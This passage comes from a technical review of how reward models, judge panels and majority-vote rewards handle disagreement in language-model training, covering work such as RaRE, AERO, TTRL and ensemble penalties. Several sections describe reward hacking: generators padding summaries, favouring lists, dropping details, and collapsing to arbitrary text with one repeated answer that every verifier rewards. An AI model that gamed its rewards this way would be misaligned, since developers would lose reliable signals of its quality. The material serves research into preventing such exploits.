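A's Borda count is the average of 50% and 32.5%, or 41.25%, and B's is the same. C beats each of the others 67.5% of the time, so C wins although it is neither group's first choice. (The example needs raters who sometimes waver. With three answers and two groups that always follow their own ranking, the compromise can at best tie.)

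A reward model reproduces the pooled figures exactly by giving A and B equal scores and C 0.73 points more. The pooled data therefore do not reveal the two groups, and the even split between A and B looks like indifference, although nearly every rater has a strong preference. Filtering out unclear comparisons would not reveal the groups either. *AERO* (2026) drops pairs with a predicted preference probability between 0.29 and 0.71 as intrinsically ambiguous, so its filter would discard all three comparisons.

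C is a reasonable choice if one answer has to serve everybody. But a generator that could ask how much detail the user wants would give both groups an answer they like better. Developers can discover this only if they record who made each choice.

Borda count also rewards dishonest voting. Suppose the raters who like short answers always choose A and flip a coin between B and C. A's Borda count rises to 52.5%, B's to 51.25%, and C's falls to 46.25%, so A, their favourite, now wins.

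A more serious problem is that choices do not record how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly well off. Most would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, but a minority badly needs the information. If 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from reading it and 20% gain twenty, including it raises the average benefit by 3.2 units but loses 80% of the comparisons. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such choices alone. However, when hidden context acts as random noise that affects all answers alike, standard preference learning ranks the answers by average benefit. Pooling therefore works for noise of this kind but can fail when raters have different needs.

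Their own method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. An ordinary reward model trained on this data preferred the harmful response to the safe one on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A distributional model that ranked responses by the low end of their range did so on 13.4%, though its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The experiment did not train a generator on either reward model. Ranking by the low end also lets the harsher judgement prevail, a choice of standard that suits safety better than a dispute over length.

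Comparisons alone do not fully determine these ranges. If a model represents each answer's score as a normal distribution, doubling every mean and standard deviation does not change the predicted choices. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this kind of problem by adding rough labels, such as good, normal and bad, to set the scale.

Developers do not have to preserve a difference in values, even when they can identify it. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) accepts that averaging hides minority views, but argues for a floor of non-negotiable standards that would exclude many preferences people have. Anyone who sets such a floor is choosing some standards over others, and can at least disclose that choice.

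### Predicting how raters will differ

LeWiDi (Learning With Disagreements) is a series of competitions for systems that predict how people will disagree. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 edition, in which 15 teams worked on sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. They predicted either the spread of labels on an item or the label that a particular rater gave.

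The best systems clearly beat simple baselines at predicting the spread of labels, but predicting each rater's labels was harder. A baseline that always gave the most common label came fifth of eleven entries at this, and on the irony data, which had 506 raters, only the winning team did significantly better (28.9% errors, against 31.6% for the baseline). For systems built on large language models, examples of a rater's earlier labels helped much more than the rater's age, gender or nationality. Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test whether the methods work for new raters.

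*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, reports similarly modest gains. Training on the spread of labels or on individual raters' labels changed which comments the models and people agreed on more than it changed their overall agreement. The models trained on the spread were only slightly better than a simple word-frequency baseline at picking out contested comments. All these systems classify text, so while they may help developers find contested items, their results don't show that a generator trained with this information writes better answers.

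### Does removing contested items make a generator bland?

Developers often remove contested items. The standard release of HelpSteer2 omits the samples with the most disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues had to restore them for their analysis. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of data labelling, adds that the usual agreement statistics improve when developers remove raters who disagree with the rest. A generator trained on what remains could plausibly become bland or evasive, since it would get little practice with divisive questions, though there is little direct evidence for this.

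Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the nearest test in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender, then trained seven models on the toxicity ratings with DPO. Toxicity fell by 0.242 on their scale when they kept all ratings, 0.158 when they used majority votes, and 0.039 when they kept only the items on which all raters agreed. But raters disagreed on about 85% of the items, so the last set was probably far smaller, which may explain the weak result.

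A fairer comparison is between averaging each response's ratings and using one rater's verdict, since both leave one label per response. Averaging reduced toxicity by 0.229, while using single verdicts reduced it by 0.146. That could mean minority opinions carry useful information, but averaging also removes noise, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The experiment also did not measure blandness. Evasive answers are rarely toxic, so if training on consensus had made the models evasive, toxicity would probably have fallen more than it did.

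In other experiments, removing doubtful items helped. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) improved results on almost all benchmarks by dropping pairs whose labels conflicted with a separate reward model's scores. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) found the same benefit from dropping pairs that models had trouble learning, and the benefit was greater in a dataset known to contain wrong labels. These filters probably removed many mistakes, so their success is weak evidence about what happens when developers remove differences in values.

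Even the broader claim that language models give uniform answers is disputed. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a prominent study and found that much of the similarity it measured between responses arose because they answered the same prompt. Some similarity remained after the researchers accounted for this, and they left the broader claim unresolved.

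To test the claim about blandness directly, researchers would have to train copies of one generator on the same number of pairs, with and without contested ones, and compare how often each copy refuses, hedges or repeats itself. The result may depend on how the contested pairs were judged. If the judges favour compliance, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests, keeping these pairs would make the generator less likely to refuse, while dropping them would change its behaviour on such requests less.

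## What happens when contested outputs are dropped, down-weighted or penalised?

Developers can rarely investigate every disagreement between verifiers while a generator is training, so they usually use one rule to turn the panel's scores into a reward, whatever caused the disagreement. The rule can ignore the disagreement, lower the contested output's reward, or leave the output out of the update.

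### Four rules applied to four answers

The four answers from the invented example show how much the choice matters. In the table below, an answer's "spread" is its highest score minus its lowest, which is 0.6 for Answer 2 and 0.7 for Answer 3.

| Reward | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Worst score | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
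| Mean minus twice the variance | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| Mean, dropping answers with a spread above 0.4 | 0.60 | dropped | dropped | 0.80 |
| True quality | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Developers can drop an answer in GRPO by replacing its reward with the average of the remaining rewards, here 0.70, which makes its advantage zero. The next table gives the advantages under each rule, and the last row gives those a perfect verifier would produce.

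| GRPO advantage | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | −0.25 | 0.49 | −1.48 | 1.23 |
| Worst score | 0.52 | −0.73 | −1.15 | 1.36 |
| Mean minus twice the variance | 0.29 | 0.01 | −1.54 | 1.24 |
| Dropping | −1.41 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| True quality | 0.37 | 1.46 | −1.10 | −0.73 |

All four rules give Answer 4 the largest advantage, although training should make it less likely. The verifiers agree about it, so a penalty for disagreement doesn't apply to it.

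Of the contested answers, the plain mean correctly reinforces Answer 2 and strongly discourages Answer 3. The worst-score rule discourages Answer 2, the best of the four, because one verifier misread its notation. The variance penalty removes almost all of the reinforcement for Answer 2. Dropping contested answers removes the training signal against Answer 3, even though two of the three verifiers scored it correctly. It also means that Answer 1 is discouraged strongly instead of mildly, because the only other reward left in the group is the inflated one for Answer 4.

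Down-weighting is a compromise that keeps part of the training signal from contested answers. If developers halve these answers' advantages under the plain mean, Answer 2 gets 0.25 and Answer 3 gets −0.74. Developers could also use the median score, which works as long as most of the verifiers are right. The median is 0.9 for Answer 2 and 0.8 for Answer 4, so Answer 2, the best answer, ranks first. However, Answer 4 still gets an advantage of 0.65.

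### Penalising disagreement between reward models

Penalties do best when most contested outputs are like Answer 3, poor outputs that only a minority of verifiers overrate. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested them in conditions of roughly this kind. They compared a single reward model with panels of five, and combined each panel's scores by the plain mean, the worst score, or

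reward = mean − λ · variance

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The five models learned from the same data and differed only in their random seeds. A "gold" reward model with seven billion parameters took the place of people. It labelled the training pairs and also measured target quality. The panel's models were much smaller, with between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. In one condition, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

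The best-of-K experiments searched up to 12,500 outputs per prompt. The worst-score rule and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation, but the plain mean overoptimised when the labels were noisy. All three rules improved final quality over a single reward model, by up to about 30% without label noise and 75% with it. In PPO training, the worst-score rule and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as strong to eliminate it, which greatly reduced quality.

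The worst-score rule prevents exploitation as long as at least one model on the panel does not overrate the output. Models trained with different random seeds will often meet this condition when their errors come from chance in training. But the experiment could not detect the gold model's errors, because it used that model's scores as the measure of quality. A generator that learned to raise its scores from all six models by padding its outputs would have appeared to improve.

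Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five models at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. They could then compare panels of separately pretrained models with panels whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they diverged once a generator optimised against one of them. On two of the tasks, two reward models with separate pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Disagreement also grew during training, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Disagreement between reward models can therefore reveal that a generator is exploiting the peculiarities of one of them.

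Panels also improved results. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-K with one of the largest reward models beat the starting generator's summaries 85.3% of the time on average, compared with 87.3% for a panel whose models shared pretraining and 90% for one whose models were pretrained separately. The rule for combining scores mattered less than the make-up of the panel. Taking the mean score was usually best or nearly best, and taking the worst score did worst overall. On these summaries, conservative rules did slightly better only with the smaller reward models.

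Eisenstein and colleagues then found five exploits that the panels did not prevent:

- A chatbot trained to be helpful wrote about half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% of the responses in the preference data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- The same summaries copied passages from the post that were twice as long.
- News summaries trained for factual consistency became much shorter.
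- The news summaries also left out most specific details such as numbers.

The changes appeared whether the generator trained on the whole panel or on each member separately, though only three of the five members produced as many lists as the panel.

The researchers attribute this to the limited range of outputs that reward models learn from. Within that range, models with different seeds make different mistakes on borderline cases, so a panel can detect the mistakes. Training moves the generator's outputs outside that range, where all the models extrapolate in the same way. For example, if people slightly preferred the longer of two summaries, every model may give even higher scores to summaries longer than any it has seen.

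Eisenstein and colleagues measured quality with both a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on that data. They found more reward hacking in the trained generators when they used PaLM 2. An evaluator that shares the panel's training data probably shares some of its errors.

### Dropping and weighting in RaRE

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) added dropping and weighting to GRPO. In their method, RaRE (rubrics as rewards with ensembles), two language-model judges rate every output against a written rubric for the prompt. The generator, Qwen3-4B-Base (four billion parameters), wrote eight outputs per prompt and trained for 100 steps with no KL penalty.

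RaRE gives more weight to a judge that is sure of its rating. Instead of reading only the digit that the judge writes, it reads the probability p(k) that the judge assigns to each rating k from 1 to 5, and computes

E = Σ k · p(k),  V = Σ (k − E)² · p(k),  c = 1 / (1 + V)

E is the expected rating, V its variance and c the judge's weight. The reward is the weighted average of the two expected ratings, divided by 5. A judge that puts all its probability on a rating of 4 has a variance of zero and a weight of 1. One that splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5 has an expected rating of 3, a variance of 4 and a weight of 0.2. The weighted average of the two is 3.83, while the unweighted average is 3.5. The weights don't depend on whether the judges agree, and a judge that is confidently wrong keeps its full weight.

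RaRE's drop rule applies when the judges' ratings of an output differ by more than a fraction τ of the scale's range. It replaces that output's reward with the average reward of the other outputs, as in the four-answer example. On the scale from 1 to 5, τ = 0.30 sets the threshold at 1.2 points.

The main test was HealthBench, a set of health questions with rubrics for grading the answers. The grader, GPT-4o-mini, was also one of the training judges in the best pair, so Liu and colleagues had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family, regrade many of the answers.

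| Source of the training reward | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | 95% interval | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.257 | 0.246–0.267 | not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | 0.296 | 0.286–0.307 | 0.285 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 | 0.328–0.349 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 | 0.329–0.349 | 0.308 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain mean | 0.307 | 0.297–0.317 | not reported |
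| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean and dropping | 0.347 | 0.337–0.357 | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence weights | 0.330 | 0.320–0.339 | not reported |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weights and dropping | 0.364 | 0.353–0.374 | 0.355 |

Averaging Gemini's and DeepSeek's ratings gave a result between those of the two judges alone. Dropping about 5% of the outputs raised the score from 0.307 to 0.347, slightly above the best single judge, but the intervals overlap. The order reversed when GLM-5.3-Flash was the grader, with DeepSeek alone scoring above this pair. The full method, which uses both weights and dropping, came first under both graders. The generator trained with GPT-4o-mini as the only judge scored 3.1 points lower when another model graded it, so the overlap between judge and grader inflated some scores.

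The effect of dropping contested outputs is harder to isolate than it appears from these figures. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini as judges, dropping without confidence weights scored 0.295, well below either judge alone. Weights without dropping scored slightly below either judge, so this pair improved on a single judge only when both mechanisms were used. When GPT-4o-mini alone supplied the reward and both judges determined which outputs to drop, the score was 0.342, almost the same as for GPT-4o-mini without dropping. Liu and colleagues call this disagreement filter their most effective mechanism, but its effect depended on the judges and on how their ratings were combined.

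The choice of threshold also had irregular effects. On a subset of 1,000 prompts, Gemini and DeepSeek scored 0.314 without dropping any outputs and 0.330 with a threshold of 0.30. A threshold of 0.35 gave 0.273, although it removed only 2% of the outputs. The strictest threshold, 0.15, gave 0.251, below the untrained generator's 0.266. Losing 2% of the outputs seems unlikely to do so much harm, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the pattern. The HealthBench intervals don't account for such differences, because they come from resampling the test prompts.

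For science questions, the researchers repeated the training with five seeds. On GPQA Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice test, generators trained with RaRE scored 0.412 and those trained with the best single judge scored 0.406, not a significant difference. When the researchers tested one trained generator per method on ten different orders of the answer choices, RaRE's lead was again small and not significant (39.3% against 38.4%).

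Many of the disagreements arose because one verifier was consistently more lenient than the other. In four further runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, the rule dropped 25% of 25,600 outputs, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating to 99.6% of the dropped outputs. Developers could remove such a constant offset before measuring disagreement.

Some dropped outputs closely resembled Answer 3. One rubric required answers to state that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother, but the generator's answer was that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated the answer 4.99 and DeepSeek rated it 1.96, so the rule dropped it and the generator learned nothing from DeepSeek's correct low rating. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the filter could remove cases in which one judge correctly detects a safety problem. They also tried rescoring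 dropped outputs later in training and training the generator on them, but this brought no improvement.

RaRE cannot correct errors that its judges share, and the results may show such errors. On the 132 HealthBench emergency prompts, the generator did slightly worse after training than before, whether it was trained with any one judge alone or with either panel that dropped contested outputs. Training with any one of four judges alone also lengthened the average answer from 1,610 characters to between 3,016 and 4,742.

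### When agreement is the whole reward

A stronger variance penalty makes agreement count for more and the scores for less. At λ = 8, Answer 2 would earn 0.06, less than an answer that all three verifiers scored at 0.1. At the extreme, the reward depends only on agreement, and some training methods use such a reward with no outside verifier. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning, 2025), the generator writes 64 answers to a question without an answer key. The method takes the most common final answer as correct and rewards the outputs that match it.

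Suppose five of eight sampled answers are 12 and three are 15. The majority answers get a reward of 1 and a GRPO advantage of 0.77, and the others get a reward of 0 and an advantage of −1.29. If 15 is correct, training makes the correct answer less likely. If only one of the eight were 15, its advantage would be −2.65. Once all eight agree, the question provides no further training signal. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward drives the probability of the generator's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

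A majority vote over a small sample may also pick an answer that is not the generator's most likely one. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this sampling error from the case where the most likely answer is itself wrong. Taking more samples corrects only the sampling error.

When two answers start close together, early chance decides between them. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, derive the probability that the runner-up wins. Let g be the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' starting probabilities, and η the size of a training step. If each answer has its own adjustable score, then for small steps

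P(runner-up wins) ≈ 1 − Φ( g / (s√η) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s measures the noise in the votes. With no gap, each answer has an even chance. Smaller steps make the initial leader more likely to win, because random fluctuations in the votes have more time to average out. In a real network, updates to the other answers also shift the balance, so the formula needs a correction. The researchers counted a question as decided when one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the sets of questions they kept training, none of the 1,792 decided questions ever changed its answer.

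Despite this, majority-vote training often works well at first. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) applied it to a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* On two of three training sets, its best results on held-out tests matched those of training with an answer key. On the third and hardest set, DAPO, it reached about 75% of the final performance achieved with the answer key.

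*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation. Each update combines changes from many prompts, and a prompt's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in its output. Wrong votes on different prompts mostly push the model in unrelated directions and cancel out, while correct votes share a direction and add up.

The team tested this by corrupting the answer key and measuring the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions). Whether the errors followed a common pattern mattered more than how many there were. When the team reversed 20% of the verdicts at random, the estimated cosine stayed at about 1. When they reversed the same share but targeted the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, it fell to 0.29. When they reversed 31% in this targeted way,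 it fell to −0.13, which means the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

Good early updates do not guarantee a good final model. Wilson and colleagues trained a model for 20 steps with majority-vote rewards, which raised the accuracy of a 64-answer vote on the MATH-500 test from 74.7% to 77.2%. Training with an answer key instead raised it to 84.5%. They found that the errors of successive updates had a small common component, which made the errors accumulate slightly faster than independent errors would. Their runs were too short to show what happens over hundreds of steps.

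In Shafayat and colleagues' longer runs on DAPO, test accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the majority-vote reward and the KL divergence jumped. The generator had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer, nearly regardless of the question. This earns full reward because identical answers always agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a smaller model. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that 68.4 grams were needed, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a turning wheel, and both answers received the maximum reward because every sample agreed.

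The collapse can be avoided, at least for a time. Shafayat and colleagues could stop training near the peak by checking accuracy on a labelled 1% of the data. Training was also much more stable when the majority votes came from the original model and stayed fixed, because the generator could no longer increase its reward by changing the vote. The generator performed about as well as it did with continually updated votes. Restricting training to the easiest third of the questions also delayed the collapse, even when the researchers chose those questions by how strongly the generator's answers agreed.

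Small datasets appear safer too. When the generator trained on the 30 questions of a mathematics competition, it settled on a consistent answer to nearly every question, and accuracy stayed high. The researchers suggest that the training signal ran out before it could push the generator towards giving the same answer to every question. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also reports early success followed by collapse, and finds that small datasets prevent the collapse.

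### Why penalising disagreement favours shared errors

The exploits in Eisenstein and colleagues' panels and the collapse of majority-vote training fit a general selection argument. It has four premises:

1. Some poor outputs receive high scores from every verifier.
2. The reward depends only on the panel's scores, and the penalty lowers it for contested outputs but not for unanimous ones.
3. The generator can produce the unanimous errors often enough for training to reinforce them.
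4. Training makes outputs with higher rewards more likely at the expense of others.

A penalty on disagreement therefore shifts probability from errors that only some verifiers accept towards errors that they all accept. The panel's scores do not distinguish these shared errors from good outputs, so they cannot be used to penalise the errors separately.

To calculate the size of the effect in one case, suppose that each of the four answers starts with probability p₀ = 25% and that the KL penalty has strength τ = 0.2 (this τ is not RaRE's threshold). By the formula behind DPO, the generator that best balances reward r against KL divergence gives each output a probability proportional to p₀ · exp(r/τ).

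| Rule | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.50 |
| Plain mean | 17% | 28% | 7% | 47% | 0.51 |
| Mean minus twice the variance | 22% | 16% | 3% | 59% | 0.46 |
| Worst score | 25% | 5% | 3% | 67% | 0.40 |

Both penalties make Answer 3 rarer, as intended, but most of the probability they remove from the contested answers goes to Answer 4. Average quality falls below its starting point, partly because the penalties also make the excellent Answer 2 rarer.

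Without a shared error, the worst-score rule would do better than the plain mean. If the generator could write only Answers 1 and 3, each starting at 50%, Answer 3 would fall to 30% with the plain mean and 12% with the worst score. Average quality would be 0.48 with the plain mean and 0.55 with the worst score. The selection argument therefore doesn't show that penalties always do harm. They can remove more errors than they encourage, as they did in Coste and colleagues' experiments. But if the argument is right, shared errors will make up a larger proportion of the errors that remain.

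Dropping contested outputs creates a weaker form of the same pressure. A dropped output has an advantage of zero, so training does not directly discourage it. But a unanimous error then has fewer competitors in its group, which is why Answer 4's advantage rose from 1.23 to 1.41.

The premise about what the generator can produce is the one most likely to fail in a short experiment. RaRE's generator trained for 100 steps, while the collapse on DAPO came after several hundred. Before a generator starts exploiting an error shared by all the verifiers, it can benefit from a penalty that would later do harm. Good early results are therefore weak evidence that a rule will remain safe.

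Developers can also weaken the argument by changing the panel. If even one verifier does not share an error, the output becomes contested and the worst-score rule would penalise it. Eisenstein and colleagues got some of this protection by pretraining their reward models separately, but the models all learned from the same preference data and still rewarded longer summaries. If nobody can find a verifier without the error, the evidence has to come from outside the panel, for example from a reference reviewer. That reviewer would also have to see some unanimous outputs, because Answer 4 would never appear among the contested ones.

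## What is gained by sending contested cases to a better reviewer?

A reference reviewer can decide cases where verifiers disagree, so that the generator learns from a better judgement instead of a formula that combines conflicting scores. Reviews are expensive, so developers have to choose which outputs to send. Sending the contested ones is an old idea in machine learning, and its theory also shows when it can fail.

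### Query by committee

Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed query by committee in 1992. A learner has a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, and can ask for more labels at a cost. It keeps several models that all fit the labels it has, and asks about examples on which these models disagree. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) explains that the aim is to shrink the version space, the set of all models that fit the labels so far. Labelling an example on which models in this set disagree always rules some of them out, but if they all predict the same label and one of them is correct, the label rules out none.

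Suppose a journal rejects abstracts above some word limit, and we know only that the limit is between 1 and 1,024 words. If we always ask about an abstract in the middle of the remaining range, each decision halves the range, and ten decisions identify the limit. Ten decisions on abstracts of random length would leave about 170 possible limits on average, because we could already predict most of those decisions from earlier ones. Query by committee comes close to halving the range without calculating its middle. It picks two of the remaining limits at random and asks about an abstract that is within one limit but over the other.

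Freund, Seung, Shamir and Tishby proved in 1997 that a learner's error can fall exponentially with the number of labels it requests. Their analysis assumes that one of the candidate models is correct, that the labels are noise-free, and that the committee is a random draw from the version space. A panel of verifiers can violate all three assumptions. If the verifiers share an error, none of them is correct. People's labels are noisy, and verifiers built from one pretrained model may cover only a small part of the version space. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) notes that high disagreement can mark ambiguous inputs as well as inputs that are rare in the training data. Labels for ambiguous inputs are less useful for training, but they cost as much as any others.

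### How AERO chooses what to send

*AERO*, whose filter for ambiguous pairs came up earlier, uses query by committee to train a chatbot. Its panel is 20 small reward models, called heads, which all take their input from one pretrained encoder. Its oracle is a larger reward model with eight billion parameters.

In each round, the generator writes 20 answers to each of 128 prompts. Every head votes for the answer it scores highest, and the method computes the vote entropy of each prompt:

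vote entropy = −Σ pⱼ · log pⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of votes for answer j and log is the natural logarithm. With five voters, a 5–0 result has a vote entropy of 0. A 4–1 result has 0.50, and a 3–1–1 result has −(0.6 · log 0.6 + 2 · 0.2 · log 0.2), or about 0.95. The measure counts only first choices. If the generator writes two almost identical excellent answers, the heads may divide between them, and the prompt will look contested although nothing depends on the choice.

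A threshold then separates contested prompts from the rest. AERO sets it afresh for each batch with Otsu's method, a technique from image processing that chooses the split with the largest value of

w₀ · w₁ · (u₀ − u₁)²

where w₀ and w₁ are the shares of prompts below and above the split, and u₀ and u₁ are their average vote entropies. Suppose a batch has only four prompts, with votes of 5–0, 5–0, 4–1 and 3–1–1. A split after the two unanimous prompts gives 0.13, and a split after the 4–1 prompt gives 0.12, so both contested prompts go to the oracle. The threshold is relative, which means that some prompts go to the oracle even when the panel is confident about the whole batch. In practice, the share varied between 19% and 66%.

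AERO filters out ambiguous pairs by measuring each head's uncertainty separately. Each head predicts the probability that one answer is better than another, and AERO drops the pair if the average entropy of these predictions is above 0.6. If every head predicts 50%, the average is 0.69 and AERO drops the pair as a toss-up. If half the heads predict 95% and half predict 5%, the average is only 0.20, so AERO keeps the pair. The panel's mean prediction is 50% in both cases, but in the second case the heads are confident and contradict one another, and a label could resolve their disagreement.

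For a contested prompt, AERO picks a head at random and takes the answer that head ranks highest. It pairs this with the answer that the heads most disagree about when comparing it with the first, and the oracle decides which is better. For every other prompt, the panel itself labels the pair it is most confident about.

The generator trains through DPO on labels from both the panel and the oracle, but the panel trains only on the oracle's. If the panel also trained on its own labels, every head would move towards the labels the panel already gives. Disagreement would fall without any new information, and prompts the panel had mislabelled might never reach the oracle. For a similar reason, the oracle labels everything in the first eight rounds, when the heads are still close to their random initialisation.

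### What AERO saved

The AERO team compared their method with online DPO, which sends every pair to the oracle, and with SEA, an earlier method that has a similar panel but doesn't choose prompts by disagreement. The table shows how often a GPT-4 Turbo judge preferred each generator's answers to a fixed set of reference answers on the AlpacaEval test, after a correction for length. The number of oracle labels is in brackets.

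| Generator | Before training | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.1% | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.1% | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.7% | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO used less than half as many oracle labels as online DPO and 30% to 40% fewer than SEA. Its lead over SEA in quality is clear only for Qwen. On Arena-Hard, another test with an outside judge, the 8B generator trained with AERO scored 17.2% after a correction for style, compared with 17.0% for the untrained one.

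A control experiment supports using disagreement to choose which prompts go to the oracle. When the team sent the same share of prompts but chose them at random, the generator did worse at every label budget, on average over three runs. The exact threshold seems less important. In a single run that sent only the 15% most contested prompts, the generator beat its starting version 66.2% of the time after 10,400 labels, while the standard method reached about 64% after 27,000.

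However, in these two comparisons the same oracle supplied the labels and judged the win rates. The results show that AERO needs fewer queries to produce outputs the oracle prefers, but learning the oracle's mistakes would also raise the win rate. Unlike people, the oracle also gives the same verdict on a pair every time.

AERO saves labels but uses more compute. Over three runs with the smaller Llama model, it generated ten times as many answers as online DPO and needed about 160 GPU-hours instead of 67. It saved roughly 1,200 labels for each extra GPU-hour. That would be well worth it if people supplied the labels, but much less so if the oracle is another model that can score thousands of pairs cheaply.

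### When selection does no better than chance

The same idea has worked less well with human labels. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) fine-tuned an ensemble of reward models from one pretrained model with 417 million parameters, using people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. For each training example, they drew 16 comparisons at random and requested the label for the one that a selection rule rated most informative, up to 4,096 labels in total. Selecting the comparison on which the reward models disagreed most was not significantly better than selecting at random, and neither were two other rules.

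To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on the full dataset and treated its predictions as the truth, so that they could compare the ensemble's disagreement about each pair with its error. The rank correlation was never above 0.36, and the ensemble was often unanimous where it was wrong. They suspected that models fine-tuned from one pretrained model are too similar, which fits Eisenstein and colleagues' later finding that separate pretraining makes ensembles more useful.

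Shared pretraining cannot explain why AERO succeeded, because AERO's heads share an entire encoder. A difference in the labels may matter more. People often disagree about summaries, so the human label on a contested pair may be close to random. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports results consistent with this explanation. In simulated control tasks with noise-free artificial labels, its method of selecting comparisons by disagreement matched or beat the alternatives on most tasks. With labels from crowd workers, no method that selected its own comparisons beat random selection.

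Noisy labels are not the only obstacle. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) used models as judges and still found that selecting prompts gave no consistent gain over random selection in online DPO, although it made each cycle take about 20 times as long. They selected prompts by the generator's own uncertainty instead of a panel's disagreement, so the result does not directly contradict AERO's. They suggest that a modern generator's fresh outputs are already so informative that a random sample teaches nearly as much as a selected one. Selection did help in one case, where Gemma-2B, a small model, sometimes lost much of its general ability when it trained on random pairs from a harmlessness dataset. Selection largely prevented this loss.

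Timing can matter too. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), selecting the pairs a reward model was least certain about worked poorly at first and caught up later. When a model has been trained on few labels, its uncertainty is a poor guide to which pairs to label next.

### A label for the panel or a pair for the generator

Query by committee selects labels that improve the committee, but other labels may be more useful when the aim is a better generator. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared several selection rules on answers from 30 language models. An ensemble gave each answer an expected score and an uncertainty, the selection rule picked two answers, and a large language model decided which was better.

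One rule, InfoMax, selects the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. DeltaUCB, one of two new rules, selects the pair that could plausibly have the largest difference in quality. Suppose answer P has a score of 3 ± 0.2, Q has 0 ± 0.2, and R and S both have 1.5 ± 1. InfoMax picks R and S, because either could easily be better. DeltaUCB subtracts the bottom of one answer's range from the top of another's, which gives 3.4 for P over Q and only 2 for R over S, so it picks P and Q. The ensemble will probably learn little from the verdict on P and Q, but the generator gets a clear example of a good answer and a bad one.

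The two new rules performed best on average across four datasets for training both generators and reward models. Melikidze and colleagues report that the rules could match or beat earlier methods with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. Both rules favour large gaps in predicted quality, so these results are not evidence for sending the most contested cases to a reviewer. A developer may want to use contested pairs to improve the panel and clear pairs to improve the generator. AERO makes a similar distinction but uses the panel to label its clear pairs.

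### The cases nobody checks

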